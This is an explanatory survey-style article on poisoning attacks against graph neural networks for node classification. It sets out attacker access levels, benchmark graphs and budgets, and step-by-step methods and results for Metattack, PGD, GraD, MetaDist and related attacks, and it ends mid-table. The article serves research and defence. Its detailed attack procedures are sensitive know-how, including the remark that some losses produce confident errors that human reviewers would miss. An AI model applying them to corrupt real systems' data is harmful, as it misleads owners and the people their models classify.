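# Graph poisoning attacks: what they need to know, what they cost and how much damage they do

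## What an attacker can see, change and aim for

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as papers and their citations, users and their friendships, or bank customers and their loans. Nodes often have features, which are data such as a paper's words or a user's profile. In node classification, only some nodes have a known class, or label, and the task is to predict the class of the rest. The class might be a paper's research topic, or whether an account in an online shop is fraudulent.

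A common tool for this task is the graph neural network (GNN), a model that computes a representation of each node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. This helps because connected nodes tend to share a class, a tendency called homophily. For example, a genetics paper mostly cites other genetics papers, so its neighbours' features help identify its topic. But anyone who can add a false edge can make the model combine a node's features with those of the wrong neighbours. A graph poisoning attack makes such changes before the model trains on the data, so that the trained model makes more mistakes.

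### One layer and one false edge

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GNN on which attack papers most often test their methods, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A}_{uv} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}$$

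The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ adds a loop from each node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{d}_u$ is the degree of node $u$, meaning its number of edges, with the loop included, so $\hat{A}$ is the same matrix with each entry scaled down by the degrees of its two nodes. $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is simply the features. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node $u$ the formula comes to this:

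$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{v} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}\, h_v^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $v$ runs over $u$ and its neighbours. Two layers let information travel two steps. The last layer turns the scores into class probabilities, and training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled nodes.

Take five papers, A to E, with citations A–B, B–C and D–E. Give each paper one feature, running from −1 (the vocabulary of physics) to +1 (the vocabulary of biology). B and C have +1, D and E have −1, and A, a biology paper in rather physical language, has −0.2. Use one layer, set the weight to 1, leave out $\sigma$, and read a positive output as "biology". Counting loops, A has degree 2 and B has degree 3, so the output for A is

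$$\frac{-0.2}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \cdot 3}} \approx -0.10 + 0.41 = +0.31$$

The GCN gets A right even though A's own words point the other way, because the citation of B outweighs them. Now add one false edge, A–E. A and E both rise to degree 3, and the output for A becomes

$$\frac{-0.2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{3} \approx -0.07$$

The model now classifies A as a physics paper, although its text is unchanged. The false edge brought in E's −1 and raised A's degree, which reduced B's contribution from 0.41 to 0.33. The other four predictions keep their signs.

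### Before or after training, one node or all of them

The weight stayed at 1 throughout that calculation, which makes it a case of evasion: the attacker changes the input of a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker changes the data first and the owner then trains on them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, write both as one problem. The attacker looks for an altered graph $\hat{G}$ that solves

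$$\min_{\hat{G}} \; \mathcal{L}_{atk}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}\left(f_{\theta}(G')\right)$$

Here $f$ is the victim model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ falls as the victim's errors grow. The graph $G'$ is the clean graph in evasion and $\hat{G}$ in poisoning. Every candidate edit in poisoning therefore changes the training run and the resulting weights, which makes good edits much harder to compute.

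Retraining does not correct the prediction for paper A. Suppose B and D are the labelled papers. On the altered graph their outputs are about 0.67 and −0.91 times the weight, so training still favours a positive weight and A is still classified as physics. In larger networks, most of the damage can come from the weights learned on the altered graph. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) altered a quarter of the edges of a citation graph. A GCN trained on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the altered one. After training on the altered graph, the GCN scored 40% on it and got only about half the answers right even on the clean graph. Testing the attack only as evasion would have shown just the two-point drop from 85% to 83%.

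Poisoning is also a more natural setting than evasion for node classification. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point out that node classification usually trains on the whole graph, including the nodes whose classes are to be predicted. When the graph changes, the owner has to retrain the model, which changes the weights that evasion assumes are fixed.

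In a targeted attack, which some papers call "local", the attacker tries to get chosen nodes misclassified. For example, a fraudster may want one account to pass as honest. In a global attack, also called "untargeted" or "non-targeted", the attacker tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues split targeted attacks into direct attacks, which edit the target itself, and influencer attacks, which edit only other nodes, such as hijacked accounts near the target.

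A global attacker can make only a limited number of edits, and the obvious objective, maximising the average cross-entropy (the standard training loss), uses them badly. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that attacks with this objective use many of their edits on nodes that the model already gets wrong, which raises the loss but hardly changes the accuracy.

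Results for targeted and global attacks cannot be compared directly. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-ran seven attacks under one protocol. On the citation graph Cora, with one edit per target, the targeted attack Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets in evasion and 33.5% in poisoning. These rates look high next to the global figures because each edit served a single node and the experimenters picked only targets that the model had classified correctly beforehand. The gap between evasion and poisoning is far smaller here than in the 2019 experiment, where the edits were spread across the graph.

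### What the attacker sees, knows and can change

Three questions about an attacker are easily confused. The first is which of the edges, features and labels the attacker can see. The second is whether the attacker knows the victim model's parameters or architecture, or can at least send it queries and see its outputs. The third is which edits the attacker can make.

Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack shows why what an attacker can see should be described separately from what it can change. Metattack uses every edge, every node's features and the labels of the training nodes, but no information about the victim model. In the main experiments, it changes only edges.

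Attacks that read node features or labels but change only edges are common. In the table of representative attacks in Jin and colleagues' survey, nine of the fourteen entries only add or delete edges, and several of those nine read features or labels to choose the edges. A defender can therefore take away part of Metattack's input by hiding user profiles from outsiders, but locking the profiles against editing does not stop the attack. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) gives a reason for attackers to prefer changing edges, reporting that earlier work found changes to the structure more effective than changes to features.

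Ignorance of the victim model is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for it. Zügner and colleagues use a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between the layers, which reduces it to

$$\text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W)$$

with $X$ for the features and $\hat{A}$ as in the GCN layer. The attacker computes edits that hurt the surrogate and relies on them to hurt the victim too. Training the surrogate in the ordinary way takes labels, though, so an attacker without labels has to replace them with guesses (pseudo-labels) or find an objective that does not need any.

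An attacker may also see only part of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann gave their attack a fragment with 30% of the nodes and let it change 10% of the edges. The GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, another citation graph, but the increase on Citeseer was negligible, from 28.5% to 28.7%.

### Why "black-box" settles so little

Papers usually reduce all this to "white-box", "grey-box" or "black-box". "White-box" consistently means that the attacker knows everything, but the meanings of the other two terms vary between papers. Geisler and colleagues justify assuming a white-box attacker by arguing that a defender wants to know the worst case.

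Jin and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who has the training labels but not the model's parameters. A black-box attacker has neither, but can still read the full adjacency and feature matrices and may query the victim model. A "black-box" attack on a social network can therefore assume that the attacker has a copy of every user's profile.

Xu, Sun and colleagues, in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2022, needed five categories to place their own attack among the existing ones:

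| Access to | White-box | Grey-box | Restricted black-box | Black-box | Strict black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | full | none | none | none | none |
| Labels | full | full | none | none | none |
| Queries | full | none | none | full | none |
| Model structure | full | limited | limited | none | none |

The five-column table has no row for node features. Xu and colleagues' method uses only the edges, but a "strict black-box" attack can use node features too. Their motivating example is a bank's credit-risk model, which is built on a lending network and open only to staff, so a customer who wants a better score has no labels and cannot send queries. The example is persuasive about why an attacker would lack access to the model. It is less persuasive about the data, because the attack still needs the lending network as input, and a customer would presumably struggle to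 obtain that as well.

Later papers still disagree on what "black-box" and "gray-box" mean. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) and *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) both study backdoors, in which the attacker plants a pattern that triggers a chosen error. In both papers the attacker holds part of the training data and does not know the victim's architecture, but the first calls this "strict black-box" and the second calls it "gray-box". Ma and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has all the edges, all the texts and a subset of the labels. They consider this realistic for citation data because anyone can look up the information on Google Scholar. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) classifies gradient attacks that use a surrogate as "transfer-based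 black-box", so Metattack is grey-box or black-box depending on the paper.

"Black-box" can describe attackers with very different levels of access. *Devil's Hand* (2025) uses it for an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the target's features, labels or neighbours. *PEANUT* (2026) lets a "restricted black-box" attacker see some of the victim's internal representations or confidence scores.

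The terms from here on describe only the data that the attacker reads:

- An informed attack reads edges, features and some labels.
- A label-free attack reads edges and features but no true labels.
- A structure-only attack reads edges and nothing else.

Metattack is an informed attack. The attack of Xu and colleagues is structure-only, as is Structack. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks "uninformed". DICE, a frequent baseline, deletes edges within classes and inserts edges between them. It fits none of the levels because it needs every true label, including those of test nodes, but no features. At each level, the attacker may or may not also know the model. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) describes grey-box global poisoning as a commonly used scenario. In the terms used here, that is a global informed attack without access to the victim model.

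### The benchmark graphs and the size of a budget

Most of the evidence comes from a few public graphs. Hussain and colleagues give the sizes of the first five in the table, and *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) gives the number of nodes and edges in the last. The final column shows 5% of each graph's edges, rounded down.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
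| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 | 253 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 183 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 399 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 1,490 | 2 | 835 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 500 | 3 | 2,216 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 58,312 |

All the datasets are citation networks except Polblogs, a network of links between political blogs. Their sizes vary a little between papers. Kipf and Welling's Cora, with 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, is larger than the version in attack papers, which usually keep only the largest connected part. For Citeseer, Zügner and colleagues count 3,757 edges and Hussain and colleagues count 3,668.

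Comparisons of information levels on Polblogs need care because the dataset probably has no informative node features. Zügner and Günnemann list none, and the 1,490 features in the table are probably one identity marker for each blog in the original data, which would give an attacker no information about content. An informed attack would then have only the labels as extra information compared with a structure-only attack.

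*Open Graph Benchmark* cites an earlier study that found information leaks between features and labels for 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of Citeseer's. An attacker who can see the features may therefore also learn some of the labels, so experiments on these graphs could understate how much knowing the true labels helps.

OGB-arXiv is larger than Cora. Each paper's features are the average of the word embeddings in its title and abstract, according to *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025), and the classes are 40 subject areas. The training set consists of papers published until 2017 and the test set of papers from 2019 on, according to *A Gaze into the Internal Logic of Graph Neural Networks, with Logic* (2022). The training set holds 54% of the nodes, against about 5% in Kipf and Welling's split of Cora, so an attacker who knows only the training labels knows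 a far larger share of all labels on OGB-arXiv. The graph is still small by industrial standards. *Open Graph Benchmark* mentions applications with more than 100 million nodes.

These citation networks are all broadly homophilous, meaning that linked nodes tend to share a label. Ngo and colleagues also test two heterophilic graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, where this tendency is weak.

The budget is the number of edits that the attacker may make, and global attacks usually state it as a share of the edges. For Cora at 5%,

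$$k = \lfloor 0.05 \times 5{,}069 \rfloor = 253$$

A five per cent budget lets the attacker add or remove 253 edges, chosen from about 3.1 million possible pairs of nodes. Each edge has two ends, so 253 edits can touch 506 different papers, a fifth of the graph, and a two-layer GCN carries the effect on to their neighbours. On OGB-arXiv the same percentage allows more than 58,000 edits. Using a percentage makes graphs comparable, but spending the full budget on OGB-arXiv takes about 230 times as many edits.

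### Reading the results

Papers usually measure an attack by the victim model's accuracy after training on the poisoned graph, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Some papers, including the one by Ngo and colleagues, instead report the misclassification rate, for which a higher value means a stronger attack.

The choice of measure can change how serious a result looks. With changes equal to 5% of Cora-ML's edges, Metattack raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. Zügner and Günnemann describe this as a 48% relative increase in misclassification. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 75.5%, which is a loss of 7.9 percentage points, or a relative drop of about 9.5% on the measure that Ma and colleagues use. The percentage-point figure is the clearest for an owner who wants to know how many more nodes will be misclassified, which here is about 8 in every 100.

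Damage can also be measured by comparing the poisoned model with one that ignores the edges. On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann compared a poisoned GCN with a logistic regression trained on the features alone. Changing 5% of the edges was enough to make the GCN perform worse than the regression.

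## Attacks that use features and labels

An informed attacker has the same data as the owner, so the attacker can simulate the owner's training run and measure the damage before changing the real graph. The problem has two levels. The lower level is training on the edited graph, and the upper level is choosing the edits that maximize the attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ after training. A higher $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ here means more errors.

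An attacker cannot try every possible attack, because a 5% budget on Cora allows about $10^{1142}$ different sets of 253 edits, and each set would need its own training run. The attacker also cannot compute the loss on unlabeled nodes, which matters most, because the classes of those nodes are unknown.

### Metattack, step by step

Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack replaces the search with a gradient. It treats the adjacency matrix like a learning rate or any other training setting, and asks how the trained model would change if the setting moved slightly. The stronger version of the attack works like this:

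1. Train the surrogate, a linear two-layer GCN, on the clean graph with the known labels, and use it to guess the class of every other node.
2. Reset the weights at random and train the surrogate again on the graph as edited so far, for 100 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compute the attack loss and differentiate it with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, going back through all 100 steps.
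4. Flip the best edge, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 is what makes this a poisoning attack. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ updates the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{train}\left(f_{\theta_t}(A, X)\right)$$

The graph $A$ appears in every update, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it. The chain rule then gives what Zügner and Günnemann call the meta-gradient:

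$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{atk} = \nabla_f \mathcal{L}_{atk} \cdot \left[\nabla_A f_{\theta_T} + \nabla_{\theta_T} f_{\theta_T} \cdot \nabla_A \theta_T\right], \qquad \nabla_A \theta_{t+1} = \nabla_A \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_A \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{train}$$

The term $\nabla_A f_{\theta_T}$ is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights are held fixed. An evasion attacker needs only this term. The rest of the bracket is the effect of the edge on the weights. When an attack on 5% of Cora-ML's edges left out the effect on the weights, it raised a GCN's error rate only to 17.2%, compared with 24.5% for Metattack.

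The gradient treats each matrix entry as a number that can move smoothly, although a real edge is either present or absent. Metattack therefore gives each pair of nodes a score,

$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{A_{uv}} \mathcal{L}_{atk} \cdot (1 - 2A_{uv})$$

which reverses the sign for existing edges. Suppose an absent edge has a gradient of +0.02 and an existing edge has −0.03. Adding the absent edge should raise the loss by about 0.02 and removing the existing one by about 0.03, so Metattack removes the existing one. An existing edge with a gradient of +0.05 scores −0.05, because the only possible edit would help the victim. Metattack also skips flips that would isolate a node or noticeably shift the distribution of degrees.

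### How 10% of the labels cover the whole graph

The surrogate takes the features $X$ as input, so they affect every prediction and every gradient. The attacks use labels to train the surrogate and to measure how badly it performs.

For the second use, Zügner and Günnemann tried two attack losses. Meta-Train measures the loss on the labelled nodes. They reasoned that a model that cannot fit its training nodes will also do badly on other nodes. Meta-Self measures the loss on the unlabelled nodes, with the guesses from step 1 as pseudo-labels. With 10% of Cora-ML labelled, the surrogate uses 281 true labels to guess the other 2,529. If it is about as accurate as a GCN, about 420 of those guesses are wrong.

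These are the GCN's error rates in percent after changes to 5% of the edges, including a reference run in which the attacker had every true label:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack with all true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

The wrong guesses did little to weaken the attack. True labels for the whole graph helped the attacker on Polblogs, made almost no difference on Citeseer and coincided with a weaker attack on Cora-ML. At a 10% budget they helped on all three graphs, but by less than three percentage points. An owner who keeps the remaining 90% of labels secret therefore gains little protection from an attacker who has the first 10%. These results can't be assumed to hold for an attacker who has only 1% of the labels.

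Meta-Self is still a standard test for defences. *RGDM* (November 2026), a defence paper, uses it as the most destructive version of Metattack. That fits the 5% results, but at 10% Meta-Train did more damage to the GCN on Cora-ML (37.3% errors against 34.5% for Meta-Self) and Polblogs (28.7% against 26.1%).

### DICE: the same kind of edit without the training

On Cora-ML, 71% of Meta-Self's edits added an edge between nodes of different classes, and 15% deleted an edge between nodes of the same class. DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", makes only these two kinds of edit.

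Waniek and colleagues devised DICE in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) to help a group escape community-detection software. With a budget of $b$ edits, the group cuts $d$ links among its own members and adds $b - d$ links to outsiders. Members can do this without a computer or a map of the whole network. The version used in poisoning experiments needs every node's true label because it applies the rule to every class at once. For each edit, it chooses at random between inserting and deleting a link.

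DICE raised the error rate on Cora-ML by 1.4 points, while Meta-Self raised it by 7.9. The damage clearly depends heavily on which nodes the attacker connects, not just on whether their classes differ. Zügner and Günnemann looked for what set Meta-Self's edges apart but found only slight tendencies towards nodes with few edges and nodes further apart than average, and they left the question open.

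### PGD and MinMax: editing every edge a little

Metattack commits to one whole edge at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead adjust all possible edits together and round them off at the end. Each pair of nodes gets a variable $s$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means "leave alone" and 1 means "flip". The edited graph is

$$A' = A + C \circ S$$

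where $S$ holds these variables, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $C$ is +1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one. The variables may add up to at most the budget $\epsilon$.

Their attack is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each round moves the variables in the direction that hurts the model, which may push them outside the permitted range or over budget. A projection then brings them back to the nearest permitted point:

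$$\Pi(a) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(a - \mu)$$

"Clip" replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If the clipped values add up to at most $\epsilon$, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise, $\mu$ is the amount to subtract from each value before clipping so that the results add up to exactly $\epsilon$. For example, if four possible edits have values 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.2 and the budget is one edit, $\mu$ is 0.4. Subtracting it and clipping gives 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.

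To convert the values into actual edge edits, the attacker treats them as probabilities and draws 20 random sets of edits. In the example, a draw includes the first edit with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The attacker discards draws that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

PGD attacks a model with fixed weights. MinMax, from the same paper, alternates between steps that adjust the weights to reduce the damage and a step that adjusts the edge variables to increase it. With fixed weights and 5% of Cora's edges changed, PGD raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 22.7%. Against a retrained model, the error rate reached 30.8% with MinMax and 29.6% with Meta-Self. On Citeseer, the results were nearly equal, at 39.6% for MinMax and 39.7% for Meta-Self. Xu, Chen and colleagues caution that the retrained weights came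 from MinMax's own alternating procedure and could be suboptimal, so poor training may account for some of the errors.

PGD looks much weaker when the experimenter trains a new victim model on the edited graph. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, ran it as a poisoning attack on Cora with a 5% budget. The GCN reached 83.71% accuracy, slightly above its 82.75% on the clean graph. This is probably because PGD's edits exploit particular weights, and those weights are replaced when the owner trains the model. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) describes a compromise that relaxes the edges but imitates retraining with a single fine-tuning step, which takes less computation than differentiating through a whole training run.

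PGD did better in Peng and Xu's test, at 80.49%, with a different attack loss. Xu, Chen and colleagues had borrowed it from Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image classifiers:

$$\max\left\{Z_{y} - \max_{c \ne y} Z_{c},\; -\kappa\right\}$$

$Z_y$ is the model's probability for the correct class and $Z_c$ is its probability for another class. The attacker tries to minimize the loss, which cannot fall below $-\kappa$. Unlike with cross-entropy, the attacker therefore gains nothing by attacking a node further once it is misclassified by a margin of $\kappa$.

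### Repairs to the gradient, 2022 to 2024

Geisler and colleagues had already noticed that cross-entropy spends edits on nodes the model gets wrong anyway. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, traced this to one derivative. If $p$ is a node's probability for its pseudo-label, its cross-entropy is $-\log p$, and

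$$\nabla_A (-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_A\, p$$

The factor $1/p$ is 10 when $p$ is 0.1 and 2.5 when $p$ is 0.4. Suppose an edit in a two-class problem lowers one node's $p$ from 0.7 to 0.2 and its neighbour's to 0.6. The first node is now misclassified, so the next edit should target the neighbour. But the first node has a weight of 5 and the neighbour a weight of 1.7, so the weighting favours attacking the node that is already misclassified.

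Their attack, GraD, removes the logarithm and lowers $p$ directly, so the factor disappears. It keeps Metattack's linear surrogate and changes one edge at a time. With 5% of the edges changed, GraD reduced GCN accuracy to 71.4% on Cora and 69.5% on Polblogs, compared with 75.8% on both under Meta-Self.

Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, kept the cross-entropy loss but changed how much each node counts towards it. They weight each node by $w = \alpha e^{-\beta \varphi^2}$, where $\varphi$ is the amount by which the score of the node's assigned class exceeds the highest score among the other classes. Nodes near the decision boundary therefore get the most weight. On Cora and Citeseer, $\alpha$ is 4.5 for nodes that are still classified correctly and 1 for nodes that are already misclassified. The attack lowered accuracy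 on Cora from 84.61% to 66.98%, compared with 76.56% under Meta-Self.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, addressed a different weakness, errors in the gradient itself. Metattack computes the gradient at an edge's present value, 0 or 1, then switches the edge to the other value, where the gradient may be quite different. The gradient also depends on the surrogate's random starting weights. In one example, an edge with an average gradient of 0.004 could rank above a better one with an average of 0.007. Their attack, AtkSE, shortlists 64 edges and samples each one's gradient at several points between 0 and 1. It also carries over part of the gradient from the previous round and averages over copies of the graph with slightly noisy features. On a GCN, it beat Meta-Self by 0.9 to 4.3 points, depending on the graph. Carrying over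 the old gradient seemed to help most.

Part of the answer to Zügner and Günnemann's open question came in Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*. They counted where each attack placed its edits on Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled:

| Attack | Both nodes labelled | One node labelled | Neither node labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
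| Meta-Self | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| GraD | 6.0 | 175.0 | 0.5 |
| PGD (cross-entropy) | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

Meta-Self almost never modified pairs with no labelled node, although they make up around 81% of all possible pairs. This is due to the training part of the meta-gradient. The surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes, so the edges that most affect the learned weights are next to those nodes. A defender who knows which nodes have training labels therefore knows where to look for edits by this family of attacks.

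Yoon and colleagues saw the pattern as a missed opportunity for the attacker. Freezing the surrogate's weights spread the edits out but weakened the attack. Their method, Metacon, keeps the training run and adds a loss on the unlabelled nodes, which trains the surrogate to make similar predictions for a node in the original graph and in a randomly altered copy. The Metacon-S variant also pushes the predictions for different nodes apart, while Metacon-D works on whole columns of the prediction matrix and needs less computation. At 5%, Metacon-D reduced GCN accuracy on Citeseer to 63.9%, compared with 65.9% for Meta-Self. On Polblogs it was no better than GraD.

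### MetaDist: soft labels and a moving teacher

In Peng and Xu's own comparison, their MetaDist (AAAI 2026) is the strongest of these attacks. It changes the loss, the pseudo-labels and how they become outdated.

Meta-Self and GraD assign each unlabelled node one class and treat it as certain. MetaDist keeps the surrogate's full probabilities, so a node may count as 60% genetics and 40% neuroscience. A "teacher", first trained on the clean graph, supplies these probabilities $P$. A "student", trained on the edited graph, produces its own probabilities $Q$. The attacker looks for edits that drive the two apart, as measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

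$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \frac{1}{|V_U|} \sum_{i \in V_U} \sum_{c} q_{i,c} \log \frac{q_{i,c}}{p_{i,c}}$$

$V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes. The ordinary KL divergence swaps $P$ and $Q$, and the swap matters a great deal. Peng and Xu compare the losses by how strongly each node pulls on the gradient, measured at the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Let $q$ be the student's probability for the correct class. The pull is $2(1-q)$ for cross-entropy and $2q(1-q)$ for GraD's loss. With two classes, the formula for reverse KL simplifies to

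$$2q(1-q) \left| \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p} \right|$$

which is GraD's pull multiplied by the gap between student and teacher in log-odds. For a teacher that is 99% sure of the correct class, the values are:

| Loss | $q$ = 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (Meta-Self) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Ordinary KL | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.96 |
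| Plain probability (GraD) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL (MetaDist) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 2.30 | 1.22 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy and ordinary KL put the most weight on nodes that are already misclassified. GraD and reverse KL concentrate on undecided nodes, but reverse KL puts more weight on a node whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 than on one at 0.9, so it keeps pushing for a while after a node has crossed the decision boundary. Peng and Xu's results fit this pattern. The victim's wrong answers mostly had a confidence of 0.4 to 0.7 under GraD, while under MetaDist they clustered near 1. A model owner who sends uncertain predictions to a human reviewer would presumably catch many of GraD's errors and few of MetaDist's.

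Peng and Xu also say that reverse KL produces larger gradients, which they expect to stand out better from noise. This explanation is weaker than the one based on the shape of the curve, because the attack always picks the highest-scoring edge, and multiplying every score by ten would not change the ranking.

The remaining change concerns stale guidance. A teacher that has seen only the clean graph makes poor predictions on a heavily edited one, but retraining it fully each round would turn it into a copy of the student and leave nothing to drive apart. MetaDist takes a middle course. After each round, the teacher's weights take one small step along the student's final training gradient,

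$$\theta_T^{(t)} = \theta_T^{(t-1)} - \eta_T \nabla_{\theta_S} \mathcal{L}_{train}$$

and the teacher then makes new predictions on the current graph.

### What MetaDist achieves

Peng and Xu let every attack change up to 5% of the edges and 10% of the labels, and trained each victim ten times. The surrogate and one victim were two-layer GCNs. The other victim was a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows accuracy in percent.

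| Attack | Cora GCN | Cora GAT | Citeseer GCN | Citeseer GAT | Polblogs GCN | Polblogs GAT | Cora-ML GCN | Cora-ML GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.75 | 84.35 | 72.14 | 73.25 | 95.24 | 95.40 | 85.62 | 85.55 |
| Random edits | 81.79 | 83.06 | 71.69 | 71.96 | 91.73 | 93.25 | 84.88 | 84.15 |
| DICE | 82.36 | 83.27 | 71.58 | 72.33 | 88.99 | 90.58 | 84.50 | 84.07 |
| PGD (Carlini–Wagner) | 80.49 | 82.11 | 69.97 | 72.54 | 85.70 | 86.11 | 83.41 | 83.21 |
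| Meta-Train | 78.54 | 82.61 | 69.41 | 72.68 | 87.69 | 93.43 | 82.40 | 83.41 |
| Meta-Self | 75.22 | 80.62 | 68.34 | 73.09 | 77.59 | 88.24 | 80.60 | 82.25 |
| AtkSE | 77.15 | 83.62 | 65.15 | 72.58 | 75.98 | 85.97 | 75.40 | 76.87 |
| GraD | 69.50 | 79.67 | 60.46 | 71.61 | 74.40 | 85.44 | 79.88 | 82.46 |
| Metacon-S | 76.77 | 79.68 | 67.26 | 69.73 | 74.02 | 82.47 | 78.58 | 80.46 |
| Metacon-D | 76.88 | 79.62 | 65.38 | 67.88 | 76.42 | 84.83 | 78.83 | 80.95 |
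| MetaDist | 67.23 | 78.59 | 57.55 | 66.60 | 68.06 | 75.63 | 73.77 | 76.83 |

MetaDist lowers the GCN's accuracy by 15.5 points on Cora and 14.6 on Citeseer, compared with 7.5 and 3.8 for Meta-Self. Most of that improvement came with the earlier GraD, which lowers accuracy by 13.3 and 11.7 points. MetaDist's lead over the best earlier attack is largest on Polblogs, at six points.

The GAT loses 5.8 points of accuracy on Cora and 6.7 on Citeseer, less than half of what the GCN loses, but it loses almost 20 on Polblogs. On Cora-ML, MetaDist and AtkSE are equally effective against the GAT. The GCN columns apply when the attacker has guessed the victim's architecture correctly, so the GAT columns are a better guide when the owner's model is unknown. Three models designed to resist poisoning also lost accuracy. ProGNN, the most accurate of them on the clean graphs, fell from 84.96% to 78.67% on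 Cora and from 95.62% to 85.61% on Polblogs.

Peng and Xu then removed parts of MetaDist to see which ones mattered, again with a GCN victim:

| Version | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaDist | 67.23 | 57.55 | 68.06 | 73.77 |
| Ordinary KL instead of reverse KL | 74.95 | 67.35 | 74.99 | 78.58 |
| Fixed teacher | 68.37 | 61.48 | 72.42 | 76.32 |
| Teacher makes new predictions but does not learn | 69.84 | 58.98 | 71.24 | 76.10 |

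Most of MetaDist's advantage over Meta-Self comes from its reverse KL loss. With ordinary KL, MetaDist is hardly better than Meta-Self on Cora and Citeseer, even with soft labels and a moving teacher. The moving teacher adds about one point on Cora, which is within the spread between runs, and about four on Citeseer and Polblogs. On Citeseer, MetaDist needs the moving teacher to beat GraD, because reverse KL with a fixed teacher is slightly weaker than GraD.

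### The same attack in different hands

How far to trust such rankings is another matter, because the same attack does very different amounts of damage in different papers. These are the accuracy points a GCN lost on Citeseer at a 5% budget:

| Measured by | Meta-Self | AtkSE | GraD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann | 6.1 | – | – |
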